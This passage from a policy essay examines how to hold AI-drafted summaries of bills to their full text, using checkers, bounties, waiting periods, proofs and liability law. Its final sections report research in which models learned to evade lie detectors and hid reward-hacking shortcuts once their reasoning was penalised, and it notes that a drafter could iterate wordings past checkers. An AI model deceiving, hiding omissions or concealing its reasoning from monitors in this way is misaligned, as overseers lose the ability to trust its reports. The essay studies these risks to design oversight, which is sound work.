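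These rates are uncertain because they come from only 26 conflicts in one department. A summary should also be easier to check because it is so short. If the water bill has 300 clauses and its summary makes ten claims, a program can check all 3,000 pairs, but this finds only misstatements.

The results for omissions are much worse. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of AI checker on pairs of medical consultation notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers could also see the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, they gave the faulty note the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time. When it was a missing fact, they did so only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Rewording the instructions or having the checker vote several times did not make it reliable.

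The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. A more cautious version flagged 24.6 and 2.7 per cent. Fox and colleagues also cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the particular difficulty with omissions may be limited to machines. A bill is longer than a consultation, and its drafter may be trying to avoid detection, so a checker could do worse on clause 212.

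### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if divergences are rare. Suppose a regulator runs one on 10,000 summaries, of which 170 (1.7 per cent) diverge from their texts. The checker correctly flags 90 per cent of those, or 153, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,830, or about 492. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 645 flags are correct.

The rates in this example are illustrative. The table compares them with the rates Fox and colleagues measured for the two versions of the method on medical notes, and assumes that all 170 divergences are omissions.

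| Checker | Summaries flagged | Real divergences among them | Divergences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 645 | 153 | 17 |
| Catches 36.9%, wrongly flags 6.2% | 672 | 63 | 107 |
| Catches 24.6%, wrongly flags 2.7% | 307 | 42 | 128 |

Automatically penalising every flagged summary would punish about three honest drafters for each one whose summary really diverged, even with the best of these checkers. It would be better to have a person review each flagged summary. If the flag identifies the missing provision, a reviewer might need only 15 minutes to compare that provision with the summary, so the 645 flags would take about 160 hours. That is far less work than reading 10,000 full texts, but reviewers may stop taking flags seriously if three in four are false.

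A flag is more likely to be correct where divergences are common. If 20 per cent of the summaries diverged, the same checker would flag 2,200, of which 1,800 would be real divergences.

If reviewers followed up every flag, the water company would have a 90 per cent chance of being found out with the first checker, assuming a hidden clause is as easy to find as an accidental omission. But a company that wanted to hide a clause would look for wording that the checker tended to miss.

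### Checkers that share the drafter's blind spots

An AI checker may miss a divergence for the same reason an AI drafter failed to disclose it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. Some were crucial omissions, such as leaving out the word that limited a command to deleting inactive user accounts. A small model tried to correct each answer twice, once with a user's feedback and once without. Where only the version with feedback was right, the researchers asked a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to choose the better version. It chose correctly for 87.7 per cent of the errors it could fix by itself, but for 72.2 per cent of those it could fix only with feedback.

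In the water bill, clauses 40 and 118 together let the company pass its subsidiary's charges on to households. If an AI drafter missed this, a checker built on the same model would be more likely to miss it than one built on a different model.

Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges that picked the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's formula, the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

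Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of the 170 divergences. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 1 per cent, or about two. If they missed the same ones 7.7 times as often, about 13 would get past both, and the second checker would catch only four of the 17 that the first one missed. Checking summaries is a different task from choosing between answers, so the real factor could be higher or lower.

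Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the small models were less accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone. A council may do better to have a person examine anything that even one checker flags than to take a vote, though this would produce more false alarms.

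*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across a bigger panel removes mistakes peculiar to one judge, but not mistakes they all make. These shared mistakes matter most when the drafter can practise. If a misleading summary has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the checker, and each new wording has an independent chance, a drafter who tries 20 wordings has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. An AI drafter could do this in minutes. The council could keep its checker secret, but then honest drafters could not use it to find their own mistakes. As a compromise, it could publish one checker and keep another for its own use.

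### Rewards for outsiders

The council could also pay anyone who finds a divergence. A finder would not need to have lost money or to believe that the fine print was unfair, so a reward avoids much of the problem that Furth-Matzkin and Sommers identified. Rewards for exposing misleading summaries are hard to find, but related schemes exist. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who exposes a fraud on the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

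Automated comparison would make such a reward much cheaper. If 1.7 per cent of summaries diverge, someone comparing them with their texts by hand has to check about 59 to find one divergence. At $1,000 per comparison, the reward would have to be at least $59,000 for anyone to do this. With the illustrative checker, the finder only has to examine the 645 flagged summaries. If each examination costs $200, finding the 153 real divergences costs about $840 each, plus the cost of running the program.

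The reward would also attract bad claims. Someone could submit all 645 flags unexamined and leave the council to sort them out. A refundable deposit would discourage this. At $300 a claim, checking first would be cheaper whatever the size of the reward, because examining all 645 flags would cost $129,000, while the deposits lost on the 492 false ones would total $147,600.

The drafter may also pay a finder more for silence than the council pays for a report. If clause 212 is worth $10 million to the water company, a finder could ask for $1 million to keep quiet, and the council's $50,000 reward would not match that. But the company cannot know how many others will find the clause. If anyone can run a checker on the bill, the company may have to pay one finder after another, with no guarantee that any of them will stay quiet.

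Whoever pays rewards for reporting divergences must make sure that nobody profits from creating them. An employee of the drafter could leave a provision out of the summary and have a friend report it. If the reward comes out of a penalty on the drafter, the drafter has no reason to arrange this itself and good reason to watch its staff. That works less well if the drafter is an AI system with no money, because someone else would have to pay the penalty.

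## When the text takes effect before anyone objects

Someone may discover a hidden clause quickly and still be too late to stop it. Suppose the water bill contains two more hidden clauses. One lets the company fine households that dispute their meter readings, and the other sells it the city's reservoirs for $1 on the day the bill takes effect. If a household refuses to pay the fine, the company has to ask a court to enforce it, and the household can cite the summary in its defense. But the sale takes effect without a court. The company can then borrow against the reservoirs or sell them, and the council has to sue to get them back.

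A court or an official can refuse to apply a clause that depends on them, but a clause that moves money, changes software or transfers authority takes effect unless somebody stops it first. The share of such a clause's value that the company takes before discovery, t, may be close to 1. A court that annuls the vote can restore the old law without recovering the property, as Georgia found when later buyers kept the Yazoo land.

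### The Tornado Cash takeover

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency to hide where payments come from. Holders of its TORN tokens govern it through a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. They lock their tokens in a shared vault to get votes, which they use to approve changes to the software. Each proposal comes with a written description, but the holders vote on the code.

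On 20 May 2023, Tornado Cash's voters approved an upgrade that supposedly matched one they had passed before. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the upgrade's author had added an extra function and used it to acquire 1.2 million votes. There were about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the author could outvote everyone else combined.

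Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* differs, reporting that the proposal's author replaced part of the code after the vote. A careful comparison with the earlier upgrade could have exposed the function if it was there from the start, but if the author swapped it in later, even a holder who read every line would have found only that a swap was possible. A security researcher known as samczsun, quoted in *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023), warned that both a proposal's description and its logic can be deceptive. Approval is therefore safe only if it covers one fixed text, and a good summary would mention any provision that lets someone change the text afterwards.

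The author immediately withdrew 10,000 tokens and sold them for $25,600. The Block reports that 483,000 TORN left the vault in all, and that the author sold 379,000 of them for $680,000, or about $1.79 each. That was a quarter of the token's $7.30 high on the day of the vote, so the holders may have lost far more than the author gained. Fortune later put the amount drained over the week at more than $1 million.

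The author then proposed to cancel the extra votes. The other holders had good reason to be suspicious, but they could not have passed the change on their own. The proposal passed on 26 May by a large majority. Fortune reported that any member could put it into effect over the next two days, which would return control to the community. It also reported that it was unclear whether the author would return any tokens.

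A council that discovers a bad clause can normally repeal it. The Tornado Cash holders had lost that power because someone had taken their majority, and they depended on that person to restore it. In an exceptional earlier case, Ethereum's users changed the blockchain itself to return about $50 million that someone had drained from an organisation called The DAO in 2016.

### Waiting periods

Users of Nova, a smaller Tornado Cash pool, had more protection. The pool held about 500 ether, worth some $900,000, and whoever controlled the voting could rewrite its software. But Blockworks points out that such a change took seven days to take effect, which gave people time to withdraw their money. The delay did not prevent the takeover, but it limited the funds the proposal's author could reach.

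A waiting period between approval and effect gives anyone time to compare the full text with the summary while the old rules still apply. The drafter still controls the summary, so the delay helps only if someone compares the two. At two minutes a page, a councillor could read the 300-page water bill in ten hours, so a one-week wait might be enough. The 1,484-page defence bill would take about 50. Ronghui Gu, co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune that DAOs should have outsiders audit each proposal, but admitted that this is expensive and slows voting.

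Anyone who finds that the summary departs from the full text also needs the power to act on it. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum on a new federal law within 100 days of its publication. A council could let a third of its members suspend a clause until a second vote. The waiting period should be in the city's charter, which an ordinary bill can't change, so that a drafter can't abolish it with a hidden clause.

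Delay can also do damage. *Be Careful What You Vote For* describes a bug at Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, and calls the episode a $162 million fiasco. Any fix needed a vote of several days and then another week to take effect, which would give anyone who wanted to exploit a flaw in such a system about ten days to do it.

An exemption for emergencies would solve that problem, but a drafter with something to hide will call the bill urgent. Switzerland lets its parliament bring an urgent law into force at once, but only for a limited time. The time limit works for a temporary price rise but would not work for the reservoirs, because the company could sell them on before the law expired.

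### Powers limited to what the summary states

The council could instead pass the bill on the condition that officials may do only what its summary describes. If the summary covers only pipe repairs, the treasurer can pay for those repairs, but nobody may connect the automated pricing system. The company would still write the summary, and the treasurer would check each proposed action against it.

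Clause 212 then takes effect only if an official makes a mistake. If the treasurer has a one in ten chance of wrongly letting it through, and the company then keeps its full value of $10 million, concealment is worth $1 million, compared with $7 million under an override rule. A penalty of a little over $1.1 million for each attempt that the treasurer catches would remove that gain, whereas under the override rule the penalty had to exceed $17.5 million.

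The company would respond by making the summary broader. The phrase "Pipe repairs and related pricing matters", which was merely uninformative before, might now authorise the pricing system. Officials would need instructions to read summaries narrowly and refuse when in doubt. Even then, lawyers would have reason to fill the summary with every power the bill might need, which is close to what Justice Breyer feared for pension plans.

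Some clauses also take effect without any official having to act. If the bill quietly ends the company's duty to test the water for lead, the company can stop testing, and the treasurer has nothing to refuse.

Courts can already strike down regulations that go beyond the act that authorised them. Here, the summary would set the limit instead. *ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes a narrower approach for AI agents, in which an agent would obtain an attestation (a statement from an outside party) covering only one transaction. A city could similarly authorise one payment at a time, which would leave less room to hide something in each authorisation but require many more of them.

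### Screens that show what a signature will do

People who approve a transaction on Ethereum often sign data they cannot read, a practice known as blind signing. On 12 May 2026, a group that included wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for showing signers plain descriptions instead. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing* that blind signing has contributed to billions in losses, including the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

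Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains that the standard uses a file called a descriptor, which identifies a particular program on the blockchain and specifies what each piece of data means. The wallet can then display the raw number 1000000000000000000 as "1 UNI", one unit of a token. For a simple payment, the screen shows the word "Send", the amount and the recipient. The wallet reads the amount and recipient from the transaction but takes "Send" from the descriptor. Someone who writes a dishonest descriptor could therefore put a harmless label on a harmful transaction.

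The drafter often writes that label. Ledger, which makes signing devices, says that a program's author usually writes the descriptor and publishes it in an open registry. But anyone may contribute one, and its presence in the registry does not mean that anybody has approved it. Wallets could not tell who had reviewed a descriptor, so *ERC-8176*, a draft companion standard, lets auditors and others sign a statement that a descriptor is correct. Each wallet decides whose statements to trust, and the wallet's user depends on that choice, probably without knowing who made it.

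The screen can also leave things out. Ledger (2026) disclosed in August that one of its apps could show one operation from a long list while the signature authorised all of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a fault that made Trezor's devices ask the user to confirm only part of a transaction. Both makers have fixed the faults, and the tests that demonstrated Ledger's moved no real funds. Both faults caused material omissions on screens that people were supposed to trust, and an attacker could have exploited them without writing anything false.

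Adoption is still early. More than 40 protocols had published descriptors by May 2026, according to Bankless' *Ethereum’s Clear Signal*, and Sourcify lists working versions for Ledger, Trezor and the Ambire wallet. The security firm Cyfrin has published a first round of reviews. Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that coverage depends on protocols volunteering and that the standard does not itself guarantee safety. Sourcify guesses that the format can handle "maybe 99%" of cases, because its designers kept it simple enough for small devices.

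A signing screen might not have saved Tornado Cash, because a holder's own transaction was only a vote. The screen could have accurately shown "Vote for this proposal" without showing what the proposal would do. A councillor who signed electronically for the water bill would have the same problem unless the screen also showed what the bill would do.

### Payment mandates for AI agents

With payment mandates, the drafter is an AI system. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 within a week, and goes offline. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which began at Google, the agent first drafts an "open" mandate with these limits, and the user approves it on a screen that no language model is allowed to control. The agent later fills a basket and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase.

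The merchant then checks the basket against the limits in the open mandate, and the company that provides the payment details checks the payment in the same way. Both must use ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even if they use AI elsewhere. If the agent chooses shoes for $150, they refuse the purchase before any money moves. The open mandate acts as a binding summary because the short text the user approved prevails over the agent's later decisions.

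The agent can still draft the limits badly. If it turns a request for "good running shoes" into permission to buy any footwear for up to $400, and the user approves this without thinking, a $390 pair of boots passes every check. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that AP2 protects a mandate after the user has signed it, but not the product listings and messages that influenced the agent beforehand. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one kind of deployment. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment was available.

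The standards are still developing. AP2's second version, which added support for purchases made while the user is away, came out in April 2026. Later that month the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for its work on replacing passwords, announced that it would further develop both AP2 and Mastercard's related Verifiable Intent framework. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, hopes that signed mandates will help settle disputes by recording what the user approved, but AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving them to others.

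EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, has released its own draft framework for comment. One proposed service would let the parties to a card payment look up what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

People are already shopping through AI agents without waiting for these standards. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports Meta's statement that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging more than $200. Many consumers remain cautious, though. PYMNTS found that 56 per cent would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise a payment. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, September 2026) that it was still unresolved who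 or what is behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

### Software that comes with a proof

For software, a ratifier could require the drafter to supply the code, a short specification of what it must and must not do, and a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification. A small program would then check every step of the proof. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code. The ratifier has to understand the specification but does not have to read the code or trust whoever wrote it, which makes the method attractive when the drafter is an AI.

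The Tornado Cash holders could have required that the total number of votes never exceed the number of tokens in the vault. An upgrade that let its author create 1.2 million votes without depositing any tokens would break this rule, so nobody could have produced a valid proof that it complied. The holders would not have needed to suspect a hidden function, because a proof, unlike a summary, has to cover everything the code can do.

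But the proof covers only the properties in the specification. V ≤ T would still allow code that cancelled a holder's votes and sent the tokens to someone else, unless somebody thought to add a rule against it. The proof must also apply to the exact code that runs. If the author could replace part of the code after the vote, a proof about the original would not cover the replacement.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, show how much a specification can miss. They modelled AP2 and three other protocols in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove security properties or find counterexamples, and checked, for example, whether one payment credential could produce several payments. Of their 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. A series of individually valid steps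 could add up to something the user had not authorised, much like clauses 40 and 118 of the water bill. For each violation, they added the missing condition to the model and checked the property again.

They also made sure that each model could reach the payment or delivery in question, because a shop that never delivers anything trivially satisfies the rule "no delivery without payment". A dishonest drafter could offer a proof that succeeds only for this reason. Even a meaningful proof holds only under the model's assumptions, such as that attackers cannot break the encryption. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested ten of their findings outside the prover, some of them on working software.

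Most ratifiers cannot read a formal specification, so someone has to translate it into ordinary language. The translation is another summary, and it can diverge from the specification. If the drafter writes it, the ratifier may misunderstand what has been proved even if the proof is valid.

### What the council could limit automatically

Software could keep some of the water bill's provisions within limits, but people would have to judge others. In this example, the bill also allows higher prices during a drought.

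| Provision | Possible automatic limit | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for pipe repairs | Reject payments above the approved total or to unapproved firms | Whether the work is necessary and good enough |
| Automated pricing | Reject increases above 2 per cent a year | Whether prices are fair to different households |
| Sale of the reservoirs | Block the transfer until a waiting period has passed and the council has voted again | Whether to sell, and for how much |
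| Higher prices in a drought | End them after 30 days | Whether there is an emergency |
| End of lead testing | None, because the company only has to stop | Whether the water would still be safe |

If the average household pays $600 a year and the summary limits increases to 2 per cent, the city could have the billing software reject first-year charges that average more than $612 per household. This would block the $60 that the company hoped to add through its subsidiary, even if nobody had noticed how clauses 40 and 118 work together, because the software checks the total regardless of which clause produced it.

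The company could still look for money outside that total, perhaps by charging separately for meters or spending less on maintenance. The software might detect the meter charge if the council defined the total broadly. It could not determine whether the company was neglecting the pipes, so the council would need an engineer for that.

Strict limits can be dangerous too. If a water main bursts and the repair costs more than the approved total, the software will reject the payment while the street floods. So someone needs the authority to lift the limit. A drafter with something to hide could then exploit that authority, for example by adding a clause that lets the company's own manager declare an emergency.

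## Who answers for an AI drafter's summary

A court can order a water company to pay for a misleading summary, but not an AI system, which has no legal existence and owns nothing. Either the deployer or the developer, the company that built the model, has to answer for what the system wrote. Courts have begun to deal with this in disputes over chatbots and search engines. These systems did not draft the texts they described, so the cases are more relevant to AI summarisers than to AI drafters.

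### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an answer from the airline's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the same website with the real policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. In effect, the chatbot's answer was a summary that misstated the full text on the linked page.

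Moffatt paid C$1,640 for two one-way flights and applied for the reduction within a week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

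Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The airline replied that the correct policy was one click away, but it did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so the case does not settle whether a term giving the full policy precedence would have protected it.

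Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement fare and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal seems to have added up the original tickets wrongly, which cost Moffatt C$10. With interest and fees, the airline owed C$812.02. For Moffatt, the award had nearly the same effect as an override, because the damages covered the discount the chatbot had described, but the airline's policy stayed the same for everyone else.

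The case became famous but is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case that was final by late December 2025, although some accounts date the ruling to January 2026. A man had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus and kept saying the campus existed even when he objected. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, when he produced evidence, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

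CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court held the chatbot could not make a binding promise itself, because Chinese law does not recognise an AI system as a legal person. The court also held that the chatbot had not promised anything on the developer's behalf. It did not regard the chatbot as the developer's agent or messenger, and found no evidence that the developer had set it up to offer compensation. Because the chatbot generates its answers probabilistically, the court reasoned, the user could not reasonably treat them as the developer's commitments.

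The court then considered whether the developer was liable for the false information. It treated the chatbot as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply and the user had to show that the developer was at fault. The developer had displayed prominent warnings that answers might be wrong, completed the required security assessments and used several layers of safeguards. The user had also not shown harm, because the invented campus had not affected his later decisions.

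### Why one company paid and the other did not

Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's fares on its own website, while the Hangzhou chatbot was a general tool that a user asked about a university. This difference also affects how much care a court can expect. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers about refunds against its own policy, but the Chinese developer would have had to check answers on every subject a user might raise.

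The two customers also acted differently. Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought two tickets. The user in Hangzhou had already caught the chatbot in an error when it made the promise, and the promise did not lead him to spend any money. Even a court that regarded the chatbot's words as the company's own might have rejected his claim for lack of reliance and loss.

A deployer that publishes an AI summary of its own document is in a position much closer to Air Canada's. Suppose a congressional office has a general chatbot summarise an amendment, as Anna Paulina Luna's office did, and publishes a false summary. On the reasoning in these cases, the office would resemble the airline, and the chatbot's developer would resemble the company in Hangzhou. A developer that sold a special tool for summarising bills would fall between the two. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reads the Chinese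 cases to mean that courts expect more care from companies with more control and more to gain.

### Later rulings in Germany

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google's AI writes above some search results. The summary began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious business practices. The Munich I Regional Court held Google directly responsible for the summary in LG München I (2026).

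Google argued that it was only showing information from other websites. The court replied that the overview made claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's article about another company, did not mention the publisher at all. Google could have compared the overview with its sources, but had not done so even after the publisher complained. Google also argued that readers know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court compared these readers to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and held that a false statement does not become harmless because a reader could disprove it. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link.

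That reasoning would suit a ratifier well, but the publisher was the subject of the summary, not a reader who had relied on it. It sought an injunction, which did not require proof of fault or financial loss. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the law as still under debate.

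DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports on a second case, closer to Air Canada's, in which a cosmetic clinic's chatbot falsely presented the clinic's two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. A consumer organisation sued, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamm prohibited the chatbot's claims. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors, who are also the company's managing directors, responsible for its answers regardless of the data behind them. It permitted an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

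DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

Rules that depend on a defendant's state of mind are harder to apply. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that an algorithm cannot form the intent that courts look for in defamation cases. It suggests that courts may ask instead whether the company was reckless in designing or deploying the algorithm, or in failing to correct it after a complaint. The same problem would arise under the law CIGNA's employees relied on, which required them to prove fraud to have the pension plan rewritten.

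### A defendant that cannot pay

Even if a court could hold an AI system liable, the judgment would be worthless. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses such defendants, who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They have too little reason to be careful, because they ignore any harm beyond the value of their assets. They also have little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages they could never have paid.

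In the model of the water bill, only a penalty above $25 million deters the company. If the company sets up a subsidiary with $1 million in assets to draft the bill, the subsidiary has a 40 per cent chance of losing that $1 million. The expected gain from concealment is then still $9.6 million, even if the penalty is raised. The Hamm court's approach might help, because it also holds the people who run the company responsible.

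Someone could give an AI drafter a budget and deduct fines from it, but the fines would affect its behaviour only if training had made it value the budget.

Damages can therefore improve an AI drafter's summaries only by changing what people do. The deployer can compare each summary with the text, restrict what the AI may draft, or stop using it, but only the developer can retrain the model. Suppose 1,000 councils use the same model, each expects to lose $20,000 a year because of omissions in its summaries, and retraining would halve those losses at a cost of $5 million. No council would pay $5 million to save $10,000 a year. But retraining would save the councils $10 million a year in total, so a developer that had to reimburse their losses would retrain the model.

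A deployer could recover its losses from the developer under a contract, but a small council may lack the bargaining power to get those terms. A legislature could instead let victims claim from either the deployer or the developer. The developer might then raise its prices or withdraw the product, particularly if it had to pay for summaries that a deployer had altered.

### Insurance and bonds

A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance, so that a small company could pay for the harm its AI drafter caused. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), insurers, courts and regulators are already making businesses bear the cost of their chatbots' errors.

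But insurance can weaken deterrence. Suppose one bill in a hundred contains a hidden clause, people discover 40 per cent of these clauses, and the penalty is $30 million. An insurer that could not tell the bills apart would need to charge $120,000 per bill to cover its expected payments. The water company could buy this insurance, hide clause 212 and expect to gain almost $9.9 million. Shavell's analysis implies that compulsory insurance makes people more careful only if the insurer can observe how careful they are and adjust the premium. An insurer with $30 million at stake would have good reason to compare the summary with the bill before setting a price.

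Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. That preserves the deterrent, but may leave the victims of concealment with nothing. The law could require the insurer to compensate them first and let it recover the money from the company. The policy would have to specify what happens if an AI hid a clause without being asked to, because the deployer would call that an accident.

A bond avoids some of these problems. The company would deposit, say, $26 million before the council considered the bill, and would lose it if anyone found a material divergence within ten years. Its expected loss from concealment would then be $10.4 million, slightly more than clause 212 is worth, even if it had no other assets.

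The bond would also be costly for honest drafters. If the company could otherwise earn 5 per cent a year on the money, the bond would cost it $1.3 million a year, or $13 million over the ten years, which is over 40 per cent of the $30 million it expects to earn from the repairs. A residents' association that wanted to propose a bill could not raise the deposit. A two-year bond would be cheaper, but the company could then write clause 212 to take effect in the third year.

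### When the deployer is a public body

If the council deploys the AI drafter itself, damages are a poor remedy because many public bodies are immune from such claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act, for example, makes the US government liable for many negligent acts by its employees but excludes misrepresentation. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. Someone misled by a congressional summary would therefore be unlikely to get compensation, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

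Ending the immunity would not solve the problem. If the council owed each of the city's 100,000 households $100, it would have to find $10 million, and most of that would come from the same households. The councillors might lose some votes, but they would not have to pay any of the money themselves.

Override and nullity rules suit public bodies better because they do not require anyone to pay. Courts in Utah, Missouri and Florida disallowed, annulled or corrected what legislatures had put to voters, and ordered no damages. A council could also require the company that supplies its AI drafter to provide the bond.

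### Penalties in training

Damages change an AI drafter's behaviour only if a developer responds by changing the model. The developer could also penalise summaries that diverge from the full text during training. The penalty would be a low score instead of a fine, so it would not matter that the AI owns nothing, and nobody would have to prove reliance or loss. But a model can raise its score by becoming more accurate or by learning which inaccuracies go undetected.

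Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples in which a model receives background information and a question, with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with a company's app. According to the app's log, it recommended unsuitable material to children. The deceptive answer denies any incident and mentions a 12 per cent rise in use.

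They trained a lie detector on the internal activity of a small language model, then simulated human raters who preferred deceptive answers unless the detector caught the deception. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability q, the lie scores 2 − 3q on average, which is more than the truth scores when q is below one third. A model can therefore gain by telling lies that the detector is unlikely to catch, just as the water company gains by hiding a clause that people are unlikely to find.

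The outcome depended on the training method. When the model tried out its own answers and learned from their scores, it sometimes learned to evade the detector, in which case more than 85 per cent of its answers were deceptive. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if the training kept it close enough to an honest starting model. When the model instead learned only from ready-made pairs of answers, deception stayed below 25 per cent with detectors of realistic accuracy.

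Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the background information, so their experiments cover misstatements but not omissions. A penalty would probably be less effective against omissions, because automated checkers are worse at spotting them. A developer could get round this by writing practice bills with clauses it knew about and penalising every summary that left one out. But the model might learn to recognise the practice bills, or to disclose only the kinds of clause they contained.

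*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem at Google. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions also became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run without pressure on the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

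The comparison with summaries holds only in part. Google's penalty fell on the model's admissions, so the model could avoid it by admitting nothing, whereas a penalty for divergence would fall on a summary that omitted clause 212, and the model could avoid it by mentioning the clause. The danger would be much closer to that in Google's case if the developer rewarded summaries that got bills approved, because disclosing an unwelcome clause would then lower the score. It would also be similar if a monitor read the AI's reasoning and penalised any plan to hide something, because the AI might stop writing such plans down and still hide the clause.

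Such penalties do sometimes work. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) summarises research in which models learned to evade a lie detector used directly in training, but a heavy enough penalty, or a strict enough limit on how far the model could change, prevented this. Damages can complement training penalties, since a developer that has to pay for misleading summaries has more reason to find a training method that prevents them. Damages can also compensate a household that has already overpaid, which a training penalty cannot do.

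### A standard of truthfulness for AI

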